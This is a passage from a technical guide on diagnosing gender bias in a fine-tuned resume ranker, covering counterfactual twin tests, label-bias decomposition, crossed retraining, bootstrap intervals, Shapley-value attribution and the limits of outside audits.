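Next, the developer makes counterfactual twins of a few hundred resumes, changing only gender cues that the ranker receives. The original encoder and the fine-tuned ranker each rank the twins against the same competitors. The comparison should use rank positions rather than scores, because fine-tuning changes the spread of the scores. It should also include a baseline for harmless edits, such as replacing one man's name with another man's, to show how far any name change moves a candidate.

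Yashwant and colleagues include unqualified candidates in such tests. Otherwise, a ranker could pass by raising everyone with a certain identity, since no qualified person with that identity would lose a place. The researchers also check whether the altered resumes kept their qualifications, but they measure this by the change in match score. The audit uses that same change to detect bias, so a change in score could come from either a biased ranker or a badly edited resume. A reviewer could check the edits independently by comparing the original and altered resumes.

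Their flip rate, the share of all candidates who move into or out of the top ten, can also be misleading. It was at most 3.2%, below their limit of 5%. But each list had 100 candidates, and each person who left the top ten was replaced by another, so a flip rate of 3.2% means that 16% of the shortlist changed. At 5%, a quarter of it would change.

### Step 3: compare labels for similarly qualified men and women

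To find label bias, the developer compares men and women with similar qualifications. Suppose the records for one occupation look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are strong candidates | 50% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate, strong candidates | 30% | 24% |
| Acceptance rate, weaker candidates | 10% | 8% |
| Acceptance rate, all | 20% | 12.8% |

The label imbalance is 7.2 points. If recruiters had accepted strong and weaker women at the same rates as strong and weaker men, they would have accepted 16% of the women, so label bias accounts for 3.2 points. If the women had instead had the men's mix of qualifications but kept their own acceptance rates, recruiters would also have accepted 16% of them, so the difference in qualifications accounts for another 3.2 points. The remaining 0.8 points come from the two differences combined. Economists split wage gaps in the same way, and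 Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo discuss the assumptions this requires in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*.

The measure of qualification should be independent of the recruiters and the ranker, since either could be biased. It could come from test results or from a second panel's ratings of scrubbed resumes. The comparison should also leave out resumes that no recruiter saw, because a missing label doesn't mean the candidate was rejected.

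### Step 4: retrain with each cause removed

The developer now retrains the ranker with every combination of two encoders (original and gender-neutralised), two sets of labels (original and corrected) and two training samples (the original and one with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation). This produces eight versions. The analysis in *ConFit v2* included neither a neutralised encoder nor corrected labels.

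Everything else should stay the same, including the test posts, the way the developer chooses negatives and the number of training records. If the developer balances the sample by deleting men's records, they should also delete random records from the unbalanced sample so that both are the same size. Otherwise the balanced versions would keep more of the encoder's bias simply because they had fewer examples to learn from.

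Ways to neutralise an encoder include erasing its gender direction and continuing its pretraining on text with the gendered words swapped. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, uses the second method.

Itzhak and colleagues crossed two pretrained models with two instruction datasets. They first checked that the original fine-tuned models differed clearly in some of their biases, because otherwise swapping the datasets could have revealed nothing. The equivalent for a ranker is to check that the neutralised encoder has a smaller twin gap than the original, and that the gap between similarly qualified men and women is smaller in the corrected labels than in the original ones. Both checks take far less computation than retraining.

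### Step 5: repeat the training and calculate intervals

Two training runs on the same data give different rankers, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, continued pretraining on swapped text reduced gender bias in a pronoun task for most of the encoders, so testing only one encoder could have given the wrong answer. Even three seeds may be too few. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged bias scores over three seeds, the averages correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original fine-tuned models, although their training method took less compute, which may explain part of the difference.

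The results also depend on which posts and candidates are in the test. To calculate an interval by post, the developer draws posts at random with replacement, as many as the test contains, and recalculates the difference between two versions of the ranker. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. The developer does the same with candidates, adding each person to or removing them from every list at once, because one person's places on different lists are not independent. A test with few posts gives only a rough interval. For example, the five posts in the audit by Yashwant and colleagues allow 126 different draws.

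Testing many occupations separately will produce some significant results by chance. Yashwant and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With 40 tests, the limit is 0.05/40 for the smallest, 2 × 0.05/40 for the next, and so on. Every result up to the last one below its limit counts as significant. They also recommend setting the pass marks before seeing any results, so nobody can adjust them to get the desired verdict.

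### A worked example

Suppose women make up 40% of the pool on average, and the four versions trained on the original sample give these results:

| Encoder | Labels | Women in the top ten | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 28% | 12 |
| Original | Corrected | 37% | 3 |
| Neutralised | Original | 35% | 5 |
| Neutralised | Corrected | 39% | 1 |

If the developer corrects the labels first, the shortfall drops by 9 points, and neutralising the encoder then removes another 2. In the reverse order, neutralising the encoder removes 7 points and correcting the labels removes 4. Whichever source the developer corrects first looks like the main one, although both calculations are correct.

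The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. Compared with the version with neither cause, biased labels alone add 4 points and the biased encoder alone adds 2. The other 5 points appear only when both are present, as one would expect if biased labels act through a gender signal in the encoder. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, recommends reporting this interaction separately and gives a similar example from East Germany after reunification. Higher unemployment would have had almost no effect on the income distribution of 1990, because people with and without jobs still had similar incomes. A few years later, when those incomes differed widely, its effect was very large.

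The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids choosing an order by averaging each cause's contribution over all of them. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, developed this approach for the study of inequality. In the example, it gives

labels: (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 points

encoder: (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 points

These add up to 11 of the 12 points. The remaining point is the shortfall in the version with neither cause. It could come from sample imbalance, the pool, the training method or incomplete corrections.

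Audoly, McGee and colleagues explain in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (2025) that this decomposition is the only method with all four of these properties: the contributions add up to the total above the baseline, the order in which factors are removed doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero, and scaling the outcome or adding two outcomes scales or adds the contributions in the same way. They also warn that contributions are hard to read as percentages if the outcome can be negative, as it would be in an occupation where the ranker favours women.

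Adding balanced samples as a third factor gives six possible orders. Each factor's Shapley value is then a weighted average of four comparisons. The comparison with neither of the other factors present and the one with both present each have a weight of 1/3, and the two with only one present each have a weight of 1/6.

Chance affects the comparison between the two causes more than the overall finding. With two factors, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference in shortfall between the two versions with one cause removed, here 5 − 3 = 2 points. If the shortfall varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and each version has five runs, the standard error of this difference is 1.3 points, so the labels' larger contribution could be due to chance. The interaction of 5 points has a standard error of 1.8 points and is less likely to be due to chance.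 To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the developer would need about 16 runs of each version with one cause removed.

### Why the answer depends on the question

Biewen objects that the Shapley value hides interactions. The table compares the ranker above (A) with another invented ranker (B) that has the same Shapley values.

| Shortfall in points | Ranker A | Ranker B |
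|---|---|---|
| Both causes present | 12 | 12 |
| Labels corrected | 3 | 9 |
| Encoder neutralised | 5 | 11 |
| Both causes removed | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, labels | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Shapley value, encoder | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Interaction | 5 | −7 |

In ranker A, removing either cause eliminates more than half of the shortfall. In ranker B, either cause alone produces nearly the full shortfall, so removing only one barely reduces it.

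In a historical account, we add the causes in the order they entered the ranker, starting with pretraining. In ranker A, the encoder adds 2 points to the shortfall and the labels add 9. In ranker B, the encoder adds 8 points and the labels add 3, so by this account the encoder is the main source of ranker B's shortfall.

To choose the best remedy, a firm needs to know how much of the current shortfall each repair would remove. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) splits health disparities into the part a hypothetical intervention would remove and the part that would remain. In ranker B, correcting the labels removes 3 points and neutralising the encoder removes 1, so correcting the labels is the better single repair even though the encoder is historically the main source. In ranker A, correcting the labels removes 9 points and neutralising the encoder removes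 7, but neutralising the encoder might be the better choice if correcting the labels means having people review thousands of old decisions.

In ranker A, the employer's labels would have produced 4 points of the shortfall with a neutral encoder, and the encoder would have produced 2 with fair labels. The experiment can't determine who is responsible for the other 5. The Shapley value splits them equally, but only because it treats all factors alike. One could argue that the employer is responsible for all 5 because it chose to train this encoder on those labels.

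The division also depends on how the developer defines the factors. Biewen notes that splitting one factor into parts can change the Shapley values of the others. Suppose the developer of ranker A treats accepted and rejected resumes as two separate sources of label bias, and the 5-point interaction occurs only when both sources and the biased encoder are present. Each of the three factors then receives a third of those 5 points, and the encoder's share falls from 4.5 to 3.7, although the ranker is the same.

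### Reading the results

Each pattern of results has a likely diagnosis, but at least one other explanation usually remains possible.

| Result | Likely diagnosis | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Women's top-ten share is low overall but matches the pool share within each post | The mix of jobs | Too few posts to detect a gap |
| Shortfall within posts, but twins rank alike before and after fine-tuning | Men and women in the pool differ in job-related features, such as working hours | The ranker penalises cues that the twins share, such as career gaps |
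| Similar twin gap before and after fine-tuning | Encoder bias | Biased labels replaced the encoder's bias with one of the same size |
| Twin gap only after fine-tuning | Label bias, acting through the encoder's gender signal | Sample imbalance within occupations, or the choice of negatives |
| Twin gap only before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning removed the encoder's bias | Labels that favour women cancelled it |
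| Recruiters accepted similarly qualified women less often | Label bias | The records omit a relevant qualification |
| Shortfall falls only when the labels are corrected | Label bias | The neutralising method failed |
| Shortfall falls only when the encoder is neutralised | Encoder bias | The method also removed job-related information |
| Shortfall falls sharply with either repair | The two causes reinforce each other | Both repairs removed the same gender signal |
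| Shortfall falls only when both repairs are made | Each cause is enough by itself | Each repair was incomplete |
| Shortfall falls only with balanced samples | Sample imbalance | Balancing also changed which kinds of jobs or skills the data covers |
| Shortfall stays in all eight versions | The pool or the training method | Cues that none of the repairs affected |

### Where the procedure is weak

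No method neutralises an encoder cleanly. Erasure can also remove information about experience, and fine-tuning on biased labels can strengthen whatever gender signal is left. A method may remove only the encoder's tendency to place women further from certain posts, or it may also remove the encoder's ability to tell men's resumes from women's. In the second case, the ranker has less gender information from which to learn the labels' bias, so the developer will attribute part of the labels' effect to the encoder. The developer should therefore try a second method that works differently. Another useful control is to remove a random direction from the embeddings instead of the gender direction. If the shortfall shrinks just as much, the reduction had little to do with gender.

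Qualification has no true measure either, but the developer can calculate how much error in the available measure would explain the gap. In the step 3 example, recruiters accepted 30% of the men recorded as strong and 24% of the women. If those decisions were fair, 30% of these women would have to be weaker candidates whom the recruiters had judged correctly. The developer can then consider whether an error that large is plausible.

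Many firms don't record gender. Inferring it from first names makes the gap look smaller, because it counts some men as women and some women as men. If the inference is wrong for 10% of men and 10% of women, a true shortfall of 12 points will appear as 9.6 points. Inferring gender this way also leaves out non-binary candidates. Twin tests don't require this inference because the developer chooses the gender cues.

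Training eight versions five times each takes 40 runs. To save compute, Itzhak and colleagues cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained only a small set of added weights. They checked that this kept at least 85% of the original models' improvement on a knowledge test. For a resume ranker, though, cutting the hiring records could change which source appears to be the main one. In the illustrative model of fine-tuning, the encoder's influence fades as hiring decisions accumulate, so a test on a tenth of the records would exaggerate its role. Omitting the balanced samples is a safer way to save compute if the numbers of men and women are already similar within each occupation.

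### What an outside auditor can do

An outside auditor can run part of the procedure without being able to train the ranker.

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Shortlists against pools | Ranked lists, including unselected candidates, and their gender |
| 2. Twins in the finished ranker | Permission to submit test resumes and see their ranks |
| 2. Twins in the original encoder | The encoder itself, which may be public, and the steps that prepare the text |
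| 3. Label rates | Recruiters' decisions, gender and a measure of qualification |
| 4. Crossed retraining | The encoder's weights, the training records and the training code |
| 5. Intervals | The results for each post and candidate; variation between seeds also requires retraining |

Ferrara's CONDOR test is meant for auditors who can see only the ranking and each candidate's gender and job-related features. It has four steps:

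1. Remove from both the ranking and gender whatever the job-related features can predict.
2. Measure how strongly the two remainders depend on each other, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Replace the candidates' real genders with random ones, drawn from a model that predicts gender from the job-related features, and measure the dependence again. Ferrara repeats this 1,000 times.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of these artificial results that are at least as large as the real one.

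The auditor also runs a simpler test of whether the ranking depends on gender at all. If only the simpler test detects a dependence, gender affects the ranking indirectly, through features such as working hours. Ferrara interprets a dependence in both tests as direct influence by gender. That interpretation assumes the ranker used only the listed features and gender. A resume contains much more, so a relevant skill missing from the auditor's list could look like direct influence.

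*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) offers more detail by using Shapley values to divide a model's disparity among causal paths, such as one from gender through working hours to the score. The method requires assumptions about which features cause which. Neither it nor CONDOR can show whether the ranker learned to favour full-time candidates from recruiters or in pretraining. If the vendor names a public encoder, the auditor can run the twin test on it to look for a gap that existed before training on hiring data. Otherwise, the auditor can measure the finished ranker's response to gender but can't trace its source.
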